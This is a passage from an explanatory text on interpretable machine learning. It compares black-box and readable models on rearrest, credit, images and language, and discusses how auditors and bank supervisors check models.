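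Suppose a black-box model gets 820 of the same 1,000 cases right, with an interval from 79.6% to 84.4%. The two models' intervals overlap, but the test may still distinguish the models, because the intervals are calculated as if each model had been tested on a separate set of patients. On most of the cases both models are right or both are wrong, and those cases give no evidence about which is better. A paired comparison uses only the cases where one model is right and the other is wrong.

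| Cases where only the black box is right | Cases where only the interpretable model is right | Difference | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 2 points | 0.5 to 3.5 points |
| 110 | 90 | 2 points | −0.8 to 4.8 points |

The standard error of the difference is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n, where b is the number of cases in the first column, c is the number in the second and n is the total number of cases. In the first row the standard error is 0.77 points, and the test shows that the black box is better. In the second row the black box has the same lead, but the models disagree so often that the lead could be due to chance. Pairing improves the precision of a comparison most when the two models make nearly the same mistakes.

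The disagreements also matter because, in the second row, 200 people in 1,000 would get a different decision depending on which of two similarly accurate models the organisation bought. Average accuracy does not show this.

### Rearrest

The best-known comparison is Rudin's, between COMPAS and a list of if-then rules. CORELS, a program that searches for the best possible list of such rules, produced the list from records from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Rudin reports that the list and COMPAS have similar rates of true and false positives and negatives on the Broward data.

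This is strong evidence that a court could do without COMPAS, but weaker evidence about black boxes in general. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, so the comparison didn't test whether a modern learning algorithm could find patterns that the rule list might lack. For evidence on black boxes in general, Rudin relies on two other studies, from 2013 and 2017, which compared standard machine-learning methods with interpretable ones across several definitions of reoffending and several types of crime. The studies found the two kinds of method about equally accurate.

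Faults are also easier to see in a short model. The first rule predicts an arrest for every 19-year-old man, even one who has never committed an offence. A judge or defence lawyer can see this and object. If COMPAS treats young men similarly, the judge or lawyer has to infer that from its outputs.

### Credit

In 2018 FICO released borrowers' records for a competition. The records had 23 columns about credit history and a label for whether each borrower defaulted. The organisers told entrants to build a black box and then explain it. A team that included Rudin submitted an additive model instead and won a prize. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues give the results of seven methods, averaged over ten test folds (ten portions of the data, each used once as the test set).

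| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 69.7% | 0.757 |
| Linear support vector machine | 72.0% | 0.795 |
| Eight-layer neural network | 72.2% | 0.792 |
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 0.789 |
| Support vector machine with curved boundaries | 72.7% | 0.799 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | 0.806 |

The additive model groups related columns, such as those about missed payments, scores each group with its own small model, and combines the scores with another small model. It came first, but the reported spread of each accuracy figure is between 1.7 and 2.9 points, so the order of the top six means little. The averages also don't show how often one method beat another on the same fold, which would be a better test. The table does support the conclusion that no complicated method had an obvious advantage.

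Even smaller models did about as well. GOSDT, the search for optimal trees, took eight seconds to find a seven-leaf tree with about 72% accuracy. An additive model with 11 columns and no two-column terms reached 72.4% accuracy in cross-validation.

These models reach similar scores but rely on different columns. Rudin and colleagues scrambled one column at a time and measured how much each model's loss rose. Scrambling an outside agency's risk estimate raised the loss of the boosted trees by 18% and that of logistic regression by only 2%. Scrambling the share of available credit that people were using raised logistic regression's loss by 23% but hardly affected the two-layer additive model. Models that rely on such different facts probably disagree about a fair number of applicants.

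The FICO data seem to be a favourable test for simple models under Rudin and colleagues' own theory, which says that noise should make such models competitive. They describe the borrowers as a difficult, high-risk group, with defaulters and non-defaulters about equally common, and even the best model misclassified about a quarter of them, which is a lot of noise. Rudin and colleagues nonetheless consider the test especially demanding, because the organisers chose the data in the belief that no accurate interpretable model existed. A bank that scores all its applicants, including many whose outcome is easy to predict, could find a larger or smaller accuracy gap. Hoadley's experience at Fair, Isaac suggests a small one, but he was reporting on his own company's product.

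### Many datasets, and models trained in advance

Rudin and her co-authors often return to rearrest and credit, but those are only two problems, and the evidence across many datasets is less direct. In the 2019 paper, Semenova and colleagues fitted decision trees of increasing depth, or polynomials of increasing degree, to 52 public datasets and found the same pattern in every one. At first, extra complexity reduced the training error. Beyond some point the error stayed roughly constant while the Rashomon ratio fell, so the larger class contained more bad models and no noticeably better ones. Extra complexity therefore stops reducing the error at some point, but the model may already be unreadable by then.

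Rudin and colleagues also point to a 2023 benchmark by McElfresh and others, who had to compile a special set of "hard" datasets because algorithms so seldom differ on ordinary ones. This can be read either way, since differences are rare but there were enough of them to fill a collection. Even if boosted trees, random forests and neural networks all score the same, a scorecard might not match them.

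Semenova and her co-authors suggest first running several very different black boxes, since standard ones are quick to run. If they get similar results without overfitting, the Rashomon set may be large, and the slower search for an interpretable model is worth attempting. Agreement is only a clue, because on a problem like the ten-valve pump, several methods might agree because they had all failed. Rudin and colleagues recommend much the same order of work, with the black boxes setting a target that the analyst then tries to reach with interpretable methods from the 2020s. They warn against using older interpretable methods for this, because CART rarely produces a tree in the Rashomon set.

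Tabular foundation models such as TabPFN are newer competitors. Developers train these large neural networks on many tables before applying them to a new one. The noise argument limits how much accuracy they can gain, since training on other tables can't reveal whether a particular prisoner will find a job. They could still help when records are scarce. A hospital with 300 records of a rare disease may have too few to fit even a good additive model reliably, and patterns learned from other tables about how columns relate to outcomes could help there. Finding out whether such models reopen the accuracy gap requires paired tests against a well-fitted additive model and an optimal small tree on the same records, because beating CART or plain logistic regression wouldn't show that they do.

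### When one point matters

The harm from losing a point of accuracy depends on which errors the model adds and who is affected. The invented sepsis alarm caught 30 of 40 cases among 1,000 patients and raised 100 false alarms. A rival model would be one point less accurate if it raised ten more false alarms, which the ward would barely notice, or if it missed ten more cases, which would delay treatment for ten more patients. The extra errors may also be concentrated in a small group. If all ten are among 50 patients with a rare condition, accuracy for that group drops by 20 points.

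The financial cost of lower accuracy also depends on which errors the model makes. Suppose a lender decides 100,000 applications a year, so one percentage point of accuracy is 1,000 decisions. If the less accurate model makes 1,000 more loans that default, at a loss of $6,000 each, it costs the lender $6 million a year. If it instead turns away 1,000 more people who would have repaid, and each would have brought in $400, it costs the lender $400,000, which doesn't include the losses to the people refused.

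Sometimes the people who will use a model can weigh the loss of accuracy themselves, as the doctors did when they left a fifth input off the seizure card. They knew how valuable a minute at the bedside was, and they compared models on the measure that mattered to them, which might not have been general accuracy.

A model that is more accurate on a test set can also lose that advantage in use. Test records usually contain the inputs as finally filed, but staff in a busy office make typing mistakes, and a long form like the COMPAS questionnaire gives them more chances to do so. A black box with 130 inputs could score a point higher than a short model on the test set but be less accurate in the office. This advantage of short models mostly disappears if a computer fills in all the inputs automatically.

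In Rudin's favourite case, interpretability added accuracy. Her team predicted fires and explosions in New York's manholes from records going back to the nineteenth century. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. But the power company's engineers could read the logistic regression models, and their comments helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about how it arose. Fixing those improved the predictions more than any change of algorithm had. Complex methods still gave no improvement on the corrected data. On other problems they might, so the case is a better argument for building an interpretable model during development than for always deploying one.

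### When to allow a black box

Rudin proposes two rules for high-stakes decisions. The stricter one would ban deploying a black box when an interpretable model with the same performance exists. She compares selling a black box in that case to false advertising. Since a company can't charge for each use of a formula that fits on an index card, she suggests paying developers a lump sum and publishing the model. She concedes that the rule, if applied too broadly, could drive companies away from areas where machine learning would help.

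The weaker rule would only require an organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Buyers could then judge whether the difference in accuracy justified the opacity. An organisation could evade the rule by reporting a bad interpretable model, such as an untuned CART tree. Rudin expects the fear of criticism to prevent that, but critics can't show that a better tree exists without the data, which the seller often controls.

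By 2024 Rudin and colleagues wanted interpretable models to be the default where outcomes are noisy and experience with similar problems has been good. They allowed exceptions where nobody needs a reason, where there is no practical way to build an interpretable model, and where a model is 100% accurate. The last exception is hard to apply because a model that makes no mistakes on 1,000 test cases could still have a true error rate of 0.3%.

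The stricter rule also depends on what counts as the same performance. Suppose two models disagree on 60 of 1,000 cases and the black box is one percentage point more accurate. The 95% interval for the difference is about −0.5 to 2.5 points, so the seller can argue that the black box may be 2.5 points better, while an opponent can point out that the difference is not significant. If the rule treats "no significant difference" as equality, a smaller test makes it easier to get a black box banned. A regulator could avoid this by setting a margin beforehand, for example by requiring evidence that the interpretable model is no more than one point worse. At the same rate of disagreement, that would take about 2,300 test cases if the two models scored the same, and more if the interpretable model were slightly behind.

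## Where readable models are harder to build: images, text and agents

The results on rearrest and credit don't carry over to photographs or documents, because a single pixel or word means little. A small colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. A scorecard that awarded a point whenever the 31,007th number was above some threshold would be easy to check, but a slight movement of the camera would put a different part of the scene at that position. Words carry more meaning than pixels, but doctors write "pneumonia" in reports both when they diagnose it and when they rule it out. Useful features, such as the shape of a beak or the denial of a finding, combine many inputs, and developers usually get them by training a neural network.

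The noise argument is also weaker here than for predicting rearrest. A clear photograph of a bird is usually enough to identify the species, but the rule connecting the pixels to the species is far too complicated for a small decision tree. Most researchers have therefore kept a neural network for the early part of the calculation and tried to make the later part readable.

### Prototype networks

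A prototype network compares parts of a new image with parts of training images. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced the best-known one, ProtoPNet, and tested it on photographs of 200 bird species. Its neural network reduces a photograph to a grid of 7 by 7 cells and describes each cell with a list of at least 128 numbers. A prototype is a list of the same length that comes from one cell of a training photograph, such as the cell containing a sparrow's head. Each species starts with ten prototypes, which makes 2,000 in all. For each prototype, the program finds the closest cell in the new photograph, at distance d, and computes

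similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The small constant ε keeps the similarity score finite when the match is exact. In one photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, the prototype for that species' head scored 3.95, while the prototype for the head of a Brewer's sparrow scored 1.45. The last layer multiplies each similarity score by a weight and adds up the results for each species, much as a scorecard adds points.

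Training has three stages. The first adjusts the network and the prototypes so that each photograph has a cell close to some prototype of its own species and far from those of other species. The second replaces each prototype with the nearest cell from a training photograph of the same species, so a person can look at it. The third refits the last layer's weights and pushes the negative ones towards zero, which discourages reasoning such as "it is this species because it doesn't look like that one".

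Chen and colleagues built ProtoPNet on six standard image networks and compared each version with the ordinary black-box network. Two versions were more accurate, by 1.5 and 2.9 percentage points, and four were less accurate, by 0.3 to 3.5 points. Adding the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, close to the best networks of the time, but tripled the number of prototypes a reader would have to consider.

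Even one ProtoPNet has too many prototypes to show, so its explanations list only those with the highest scores. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) uses an example with two penguin species and five prototypes to show what can go wrong.

| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Similarity, photo 1 | Similarity, photo 2 |
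|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back and white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal's beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal's yellow crest | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

The royal penguin gets 115 points for both photos. The emperor penguin gets 47 for the first and 137 for the second, so the answer changes from royal to emperor. The top prototype is a royal penguin's beak in both cases, so an explanation that gives only that prototype stays the same.

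Soria and colleagues then calculated how many of the top prototypes an explanation must include before the remaining ones can no longer change the answer. The average was 239 for their bird model and 25 for a model of cars, and it was below ten only for handwritten digits. They conclude that nearly all the original ten-prototype explanations for these models are misleading. Anyone can still check the full sum, but it has up to 2,000 terms, so ProtoPNet is structured like a scorecard but is much longer. Wrong predictions needed longer explanations than correct ones (352 prototypes against 217 for birds), so an unusually long explanation might serve as a warning that the prediction is wrong.

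### When similar means something else

The similarity scores come from the neural network, and a person can't check them by looking at the two pictures. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, altered photographs of birds with noise too faint to see. ProtoPNet still predicted the right species, but its explanation matched a prototype of a bird's head to the bird's stomach, with a higher score than the real head had received.

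Someone has to design that noise, but the other experiment by Hoffmann and colleagues needs no attacker. They saved the training photographs of half the species as heavily compressed JPEG files, which leaves marks that people barely notice. The trained network then gave high similarity scores to compressed test photographs of those species and much lower scores to the uncompressed originals, although the two looked alike. It had evidently learned to use the compression marks, while its explanations still pointed to parts of the bird. A hospital that combined scans from two machines could create the same problem, and a doctor would find it harder to spot than a birdwatcher would. Hoffmann and colleagues found that training on altered images made the networks more robust but less accurate.

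Prototypes can also expose a model's faults. The survey *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) describes a model of skin lesions that learned a prototype of the coloured patches that appeared only in photographs of benign lesions. Anyone looking at that prototype could see that it was unrelated to the disease, and some systems let a user remove such a prototype and retrain. The survey covers 53 papers, 42 of them about images and only two about text. Its overall assessment is unfavourable because prototype networks are often less accurate and slower than black boxes, and training one twice can produce different prototypes. None of the 53 papers offered a solution to the problems of safety and practical use that the survey lists.

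### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model predicts features that people have named and then makes its decision from those predictions alone. In symbols,

concepts = g(image), decision = f(concepts)

where g is a neural network and f can be a weighted sum or a small tree. For a skin lesion, g might return 0.9 for an irregular border, 0.2 for asymmetry and 0.7 for more than one colour, and f turns those three numbers into a risk. A dermatologist who disagrees about the asymmetry can change the 0.2 and recalculate. With prototypes she would have to work out for herself what the matching parts have in common. The price is that somebody has to choose the concepts and label them in thousands of images, so newer versions often take concepts from a model trained on images and captions.

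Such models can be nearly as accurate as the network they are built on. *DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) reports that DN-CBM, a concept bottleneck built on the image network CLIP, reached 79.5% on ImageNet, a test with 1,000 kinds of object. CLIP itself reached 80.2%. Both scored 55.1% on a test of recognising places.

High accuracy can be suspicious, because the concept scores may carry information beyond the concepts they are named after, a problem researchers call leakage. Suppose doctors usually put a ruler beside lesions they already think are dangerous. If developers train g and f together to make the final decision as accurate as possible, g may learn to give an irregular border a score of 0.92 when there is a ruler in the picture and 0.88 when there isn't. A tree that tests whether the border score is above 0.90 is then testing for the ruler. The dermatologist reads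 both scores as "irregular border". If she corrects the 0.88 to 1 because the border is plainly irregular, she unknowingly makes the tree treat the picture as if it had a ruler in it.

Developers can round every concept score to yes or no before passing it to f. This reduces hidden information but doesn't eliminate it, because g's wrong yes answers can still follow a pattern that helps f decide. Developers can also train g only to match the concept labels. Training then no longer rewards g for adding other information to the scores, though the scores may still happen to reflect other features of the image. To check for hidden information, developers can give f the true concept labels in place of g's scores. If f's decisions get worse, the scores contained information besides the concepts.

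DisParQ, Pardyl and colleagues' own model, gets some of its accuracy from information outside its readable concepts. It assigns each small region of an image to one of 1,024 visual parts, such as a wheel or a wing, and allows at most 16 parts per image. It learns the parts without labels, and scored 83.2% on ImageNet, against 83.4% for the network it is built on. But it also stores a code for how each part looks in that particular image, and removing those codes lowered accuracy by 12.2 points. A second neural network then combines the parts and codes, so nobody can add up the result by hand. In a test with 120 people, participants who saw examples of a part picked the matching region in a new image 69% of the time, against 60% and 53% for two rival methods and 25% for guessing. Pardyl and colleagues warn that a part can look coherent and still reflect a spurious correlation.

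### Readable rules for the easy cases

A hybrid model applies readable rules to the cases they cover and passes the rest to a black box. It can be used on tables as well, and Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, give an example trained on the COMPAS court data:

- no prior crimes and aged 30 or over: predict no rearrest
- more than five prior crimes and aged 24 to 30: predict rearrest
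- one to three prior crimes and aged 30 or over: predict no rearrest
- everyone else: use a random forest

The model's transparency is the proportion of cases that the rules decide. A developer can raise it by adding rules, though this usually makes the model somewhat less accurate. HybridCORELS, one of the training methods in the study, searches for the best rule list that covers at least a chosen proportion of cases.

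None of the three rules applies to anyone under 24, so a 20-year-old defendant always gets a decision from the forest. Jabbar Zare and colleagues measured how common such gaps are by comparing the share of each age, gender and racial group that the rules covered. They used four training methods and three datasets, on rearrest, income and employment, and retrained each configuration 1,000 times on random resamples of the data to collect many models of similar accuracy. In several settings, the readable rules decided almost every case in one group and almost none in another, a gap of close to 100 percentage points. The gaps were typically largest when the rules decided between a quarter and three quarters of all cases. In the COMPAS data, one method's rules covered African-American defendants less often than other racial groups.

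Chance also affected who got a readable decision. Two hybrid models could be about equally accurate while one decided a person's case by a rule and the other sent it to the black box. A defendant refused bail could read the reason only if the court happened to have bought the first model.

Jabbar Zare and colleagues reduced the group gaps by making HybridCORELS reject any rule list whose coverage differed between groups by more than five points in the training data. The gaps also shrank on new cases, with little change in accuracy and only slightly longer rule lists. On the COMPAS data, tightening the limit for men and women from 25 points to 5 also narrowed the difference between them in how often the most transparent models correctly flagged people who reoffended, from about 25 points to 18. The limit did not reduce the arbitrary treatment of individuals. It also equalises only the share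 of readable decisions, so a developer could meet it by sending more of the favoured group to the black box, unless overall coverage must also meet a minimum.

Hybrid models use a black box for the cases their rules handle worst. Those are often the hard cases, where a person would most want to see the reasoning.

### Language models that extract facts or write rules

A language model can turn a document into a table, and a readable rule can then make the decision. Suppose a hospital has a language model read the neurologist's EEG report and fill in the six items of the 2HELPS2B seizure card. People can still check the addition, but they can't follow how the language model arrived at each item. If it misreads "no epileptiform discharges" and awards the point for discharges, a total of 2 becomes 3 and the stated risk rises from 27% to 50%.

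The hospital can require the language model to quote the sentence in the report that supports each point, so that a nurse can check it in seconds. This catches invented findings more easily than missed ones, because a missed finding comes with no quotation to check. The hospital also needs to retest the extraction whenever the supplier changes the language model, even though the card stays the same.

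A language model can also help earlier, by proposing the rules. It might suggest that a lender combine missed payments with a recent loss of income, and an ordinary search program could then test that condition on past records. The model's opacity matters less here because the lender can read the rule, measure its errors and run it without the language model, even though it may never learn why the model proposed it. The lender loses this advantage if the rule contains a condition such as "the applicant's explanation is plausible", because a language model or a person then has to judge every new case.

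Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon in the Streets*, studied a related design for driving, without a language model. Their system describes a traffic scene as pairs of objects with relations such as "very close" or "far". Models made of decision trees then pick the object that caused the car's action, such as a pedestrian it slowed down for. They trained 100 such models, all within 2% of one another in performance, and found that the models differed significantly in which relations mattered, so naming the inputs did not produce a single explanation. They also acknowledge that tree models large enough to be useful may need the same post-hoc explanation methods as black boxes. A car using this design would still need a neural network to find the pedestrian in the camera image.

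### Agents and general-purpose language models

Researchers have made some simple agents partly readable. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a program that drives in a racing game and explains each decision by its similarity to typical situations, called prototypes. It also reports a test with two groups of 25 people, one of which saw the prototypes. Seeing them helped people anticipate when the program would fail but did not make people more confident overall. But a racing game has only a few possible actions. An AI agent built on a language model can write any text and call many tools, so a manageable set of prototypes would leave out most of what it might do.

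A more direct approach is to train a language model whose internal connections people can follow. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, forced nearly all the weights in small language models to be zero, so that each unit was connected to only a few others. They then removed everything a particular task did not need, leaving a calculation inside the network that a person can check. When a model had to close a quotation in computer code, for example, one unit detected quotation marks, another distinguished single from double, and a later step copied the right kind to the end.

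These models needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary networks of the same ability. The researchers also had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, while large language models have many billions. The readable parts covered only narrow tasks that the researchers had chosen in advance, not everything a model does.

The start-up Guide Labs worked at a larger scale with Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion weights released in February 2026. The model passes its internal calculations through a layer of concepts before it produces each piece of text. This is a concept bottleneck for language, so the same doubts apply. Most of the network remains opaque, and a concept's score may carry more information than its name suggests.

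As of October 2026, no interpretable model can replace a leading general-purpose language model, or an agent built on one, at comparable ability. An organisation can still avoid leaving the high-consequence decision to the agent. A lender could let an agent collect payslips and fill in the application form, then use a published scorecard to approve or refuse the loan. The applicant could check how her score was added up, and could spot and correct a mistyped income if the lender showed her the completed form.

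## How model size limits what an auditor can summarise and check

An auditor usually reports a summary of a model instead of handing over the whole model. For example, she reports that a lender's model refuses people who have two missed payments and use most of their available credit, and managers act on that sentence. A summary is faithful if a reader can work out from it alone what the model would do. It can be exact, matching the model in every case, or approximate, matching it in a share of cases that researchers call its fidelity.

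A summary with 98% fidelity may hide a serious problem, depending on which cases make up the other 2%. If the summary is wrong about 20 of 1,000 past applicants and all 20 are self-employed, it misdescribes how the model treats self-employed people. Fidelity is also measured only on the cases someone tested, so the model may treat an applicant with an unusual combination of facts in a way the summary doesn't describe.

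### Terms, leaves, interactions and bits

Developers usually measure a model's size by counting its parts, such as the terms in a scorecard or additive model, or the leaves in a tree. They may also count interactions, where the effect of one input depends on another. A more general measure is description length, the number of bits needed to write the model down in a fixed notation.

These measures can rank the same models differently. An alarm that goes off when at least three of six warning signs are present can be written as a scorecard with six terms of one point each. As a decision tree it needs 35 leaves, because each branch needs its own count of the signs so far. A tree with four leaves describes the pump that fails when exactly one of its two valves is open, but a scorecard can't describe it without an interaction term. A tree for the ten-valve pump needs 1,024 leaves, although "it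 fails when an odd number of valves are open" describes the pump completely.

Description length measures all of these on one scale, in bits. A tree with eight leaves, for example, has seven tests. If each test uses one of 40 yes-or-no inputs, naming that input takes six bits, so the seven tests take 42 bits. Identifying the tree's shape takes another nine bits and recording the leaves' predictions takes eight, for a total of 59. But the total depends on the notation. The sentence about ten valves is short only because English has a word for "odd", and a term called "debt burden" may stand for thirty lines of code.

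None of these numbers measures human understanding, which also depends on what the reader knows and what she wants to find out. A cardiologist may read a twelve-term heart score faster than a five-term formula made of unfamiliar ratios. She can follow the few tests that a large decision tree applies to one patient and still not know which group the tree treats worst. Even someone who has read all five terms of a small model may miss what is wrong with it. A size limit is still useful as a warning, because someone who has read only 50 of a model's 400 terms has not checked the model.

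### Sixty-four cases or a trillion

A model with six yes-or-no inputs has 2⁶ = 64 possible input combinations. An auditor can run the model on all of them, print the answers on one page and read them in about an hour. She doesn't need to know how the model works, so she can fully check even a black box if it has this few inputs.

Forty yes-or-no inputs give 2⁴⁰ combinations, about 1.1 trillion. A computer scoring a million cases a second would finish in 13 days, but a person reading one answer a second would need about 35,000 years. The auditor therefore has to sample the cases or rely on the model's structure.

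Sampling works well for finding common faults. If an auditor tries 3,000 random combinations of inputs and finds no wrong answer, she can be 95% confident that the model is wrong on fewer than about one in a thousand. If there are a trillion possible combinations, that could still be a billion wrong answers. A fault that appears only when 20 particular yes/no inputs have particular values affects about one combination in a million, and 10,000 random tests have a 1% chance of finding it. Random combinations also include people who couldn't exist, such as a 19-year-old who has held a mortgage for 20 years. Sampling past applicants avoids that problem but gives her few examples of unusual people.

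A model's structure can let an auditor check many cases at once. The eight-leaf tree sorts all 1.1 trillion combinations into eight groups, so she can check them all by reading eight predictions. In an additive model without interactions, a positive weight for a missed payment proves that a missed payment never lowers anyone's predicted risk. If the model also has a term for every pair of inputs, 39 of the 780 pairs involve the missed payment. To find the worst case, she has to add the negative terms among those 39 to the original weight, which is tedious but possible. When inputs can combine in any number, as in a large forest of trees, a person may be unable to carry out any calculation of this kind.

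Most possible models have no short exact summary. Six yes-or-no inputs give 64 cases, and there are 2⁶⁴ ways to assign yes or no to them. Listing a model's 64 answers takes 64 bits. There are fewer than 2⁵⁴ descriptions shorter than 54 bits, so fewer than one model in a thousand can be described that briefly. A program that searches for a small tree or scorecard considers only the rare models that have short descriptions.

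### Auditing the pneumonia model

The best-known audit of an additive model concerns records of pneumonia patients. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models on such records to help decide which patients to admit to hospital. A neural network predicted deaths best, but a program that produced readable rules learned the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. Doctors traced this rule to the intensive care that asthmatic patients usually received. The researchers could have corrected the network for asthma, but they rejected it because it might have learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed.

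Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) returned to the problem in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, fitting an additive model to 46 columns of data on 14,199 patients. The model learned the same thing about asthma, but this time anyone who looked at the asthma term could see it.

An auditor of such a model starts by reading every curve and checking how many patients are behind each part of it, because a sudden drop in risk at age 100 may come from a handful of people. She then asks whether each shape makes medical sense, as a higher risk at greater ages does. If one doesn't, such as a lower risk with asthma, she has to find out whether the cause is a coding mistake, chance or the way hospitals treated these patients. She can't learn this from the model, so she needs doctors who know how the hospitals worked. Caruana and colleagues' model also gave a lower risk to patients with a history of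 chest pain, which may have a similar explanation.

The next step is to correct the term. If she deletes the asthma column and retrains the model, other columns that go with asthma, such as wheezing, can take over its effect and make the fault harder to see. It is safer to train with the column and then either set its contribution to zero or replace it with a positive value chosen by doctors, which would reflect their judgement rather than the data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that asthma adds −0.4 to the log-odds and a patient's total is −2.0, a risk of 12%. Setting the asthma term to zero raises the total to −1.6 and the risk to 17%. If the hospital admits patients above 15%, this patient would now be admitted instead of sent home.

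Finally, she tests the model again, and it will probably score slightly worse after the correction. The asthmatic patients in the test records also received intensive care and had a low death rate, so the original mistake still improves the score. A developer who accepted only changes that improved the test score would undo the correction. The new test can show whether predictions for everyone else stayed the same and how many patients crossed the admission threshold. It can't show how many asthmatic patients would die with ordinary care, because the hospitals rarely gave it to them.

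The time this procedure takes depends on the number of curves. At a minute each, 46 curves take less than an hour. Caruana and colleagues also built a model of hospital readmission with nearly 4,000 columns, which would take about 67 hours at the same pace, not counting interactions. They sorted the terms by how much each contributed to a patient's prediction. This helps a doctor understand that prediction, but a fault that affects a few patients could rank low on every other patient's list.

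### Readers who miss the error

People who can see how a model works may still miss its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports preregistered experiments on this with 3,800 participants. In the first, 1,250 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some participants could see its weights, while others saw only its predictions. For each apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate.

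People who saw the weights of the two-fact model were best at guessing its predictions, but they did not follow those predictions noticeably more closely than the other groups did. The researchers also included an apartment with three bathrooms and only one bedroom, which the model priced far too high. Participants who saw the weights corrected this mistake less than those who saw only the output.

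The researchers suspected that the extra numbers had distracted people from the apartment. In a later experiment they pointed out the unusual features, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights largely disappeared. Similarly, a lender's software could flag applications that differ from most of the training records before a loan officer reads the model's calculation.

These participants were not trained auditors, and they were judging individual apartments rather than searching a model for faults. The result therefore applies more to a loan officer than to an auditor who spends a week reading a model's curves. It still weakens the common argument that staff will catch a readable model's mistakes in daily use because they can read it.

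### Auditing from outside

An auditor with query access can submit inputs and see outputs, but can't see the model or its records. She could find the asthma fault by submitting the same patient twice, with and without asthma. If she knows that the model is additive, without interactions, and it gives exact probabilities, she can recover the whole model. With 40 yes-or-no inputs, this takes 41 queries, one for a starting case and one for each input changed alone. But these queries can't prove that the model is additive, because an owner could supply a model that gives the same 41 answers and behaves differently when two inputs change together.

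Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a rigorous audit requires more than querying the model. An auditor who sees only outputs has trouble finding rare failures and explaining them. An auditor with access to a neural network's weights and internal calculations can compute which small changes to an input affect the output most, study parts of the network separately, or retrain it to see whether it has abilities that ordinary prompts don't reveal. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see the training data, the documentation and the developer's own test results.

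The pneumonia case supports the argument for giving auditors documentation. An auditor who opens the model can see that asthma lowers the predicted risk, but the model contains no information about intensive care. She would learn about that from a description of the patients and their treatment. Access to the weights is more useful for a small model, because she can read them. With a large neural network, the weights let her run better tests, but she still can't read the calculation. Because owners have trade secrets to protect, Casper and colleagues suggest ways to give auditors access without giving them a copy, such as having them work on secure premises.

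### What several good models reveal about the data

An auditor may also want to see models that the owner didn't choose. If a lender passed over an equally accurate scorecard that treated young applicants better, the auditor would find it in the lender's Rashomon set, the set of near-best models. But in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that disclosing such a set can leak information about the training records.

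A single small tree reveals little about its training records. Hsu and colleagues prove that the information it can carry about them grows at most in proportion to its number of leaves times the logarithm of the number of columns. On average, a tree can't reveal more bits than it takes to write down. The eight-leaf tree above takes 59 bits, while a hundred records with 40 yes-or-no columns contain up to 4,000. But 200 different trees of that size could together carry up to 11,800 bits, although much of this would be repetition.

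To measure the leak, Hsu and colleagues took 100 records, found near-best trees for them, and gave up to 200 of the trees to a program that tries to reconstruct training data. The reconstruction was more accurate when they chose trees whose predictions differed widely than when they chose trees close to the best one. But the same variety lets the owner switch to a different tree if someone finds inputs that fool the one in use.

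A hundred records is a small dataset, and the danger to any one person probably shrinks as the dataset grows. Hsu and colleagues distinguish learning the general pattern of the data from learning whether a particular person is in it. They prove that when one record changes, every model in the Rashomon set stays in it if the allowed margin of error widens by 2/n, where n is the number of records. That is 2 percentage points for 100 records but 0.002 percentage points for 100,000, so with a large dataset the set looks nearly the same with or without any one person. A hospital that studies a rare disease has more reason to worry than a national lender. The hospital could show an auditor the whole set under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the model it uses.

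### What bank supervisors ask for

American banks have some of the most developed practices for checking models. From 2011 they followed guidance known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, supervisors replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, issued jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on credit-scoring models.

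Under the new guidance, a bank normally validates a model before its first use. Validators examine its design, assumptions and data, compare its outputs with what happened, and keep monitoring it as conditions change. The guidance calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent of the developers and have enough standing to get a model changed. More complex and more important models need more rigorous testing. If the seller of a model withholds its code or data, the bank is still supposed to understand the design and check the results.

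Guidance from the Federal Reserve and its partners does not require interpretable models. Where checking a model's theory is impractical, it allows banks to use interpretability measures or compare the model with others instead, so a bank could use a black box with a post-hoc explanation. The guidance is also unenforceable. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act on legal violations or unsafe practices caused by poor model management.

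Its definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules not based on statistical, economic or financial theory. A scorecard fitted to past loans arguably counts as a model, while a five-line rule that credit officers wrote from experience probably doesn't, even though either could wrongly deny loans to thousands of people.

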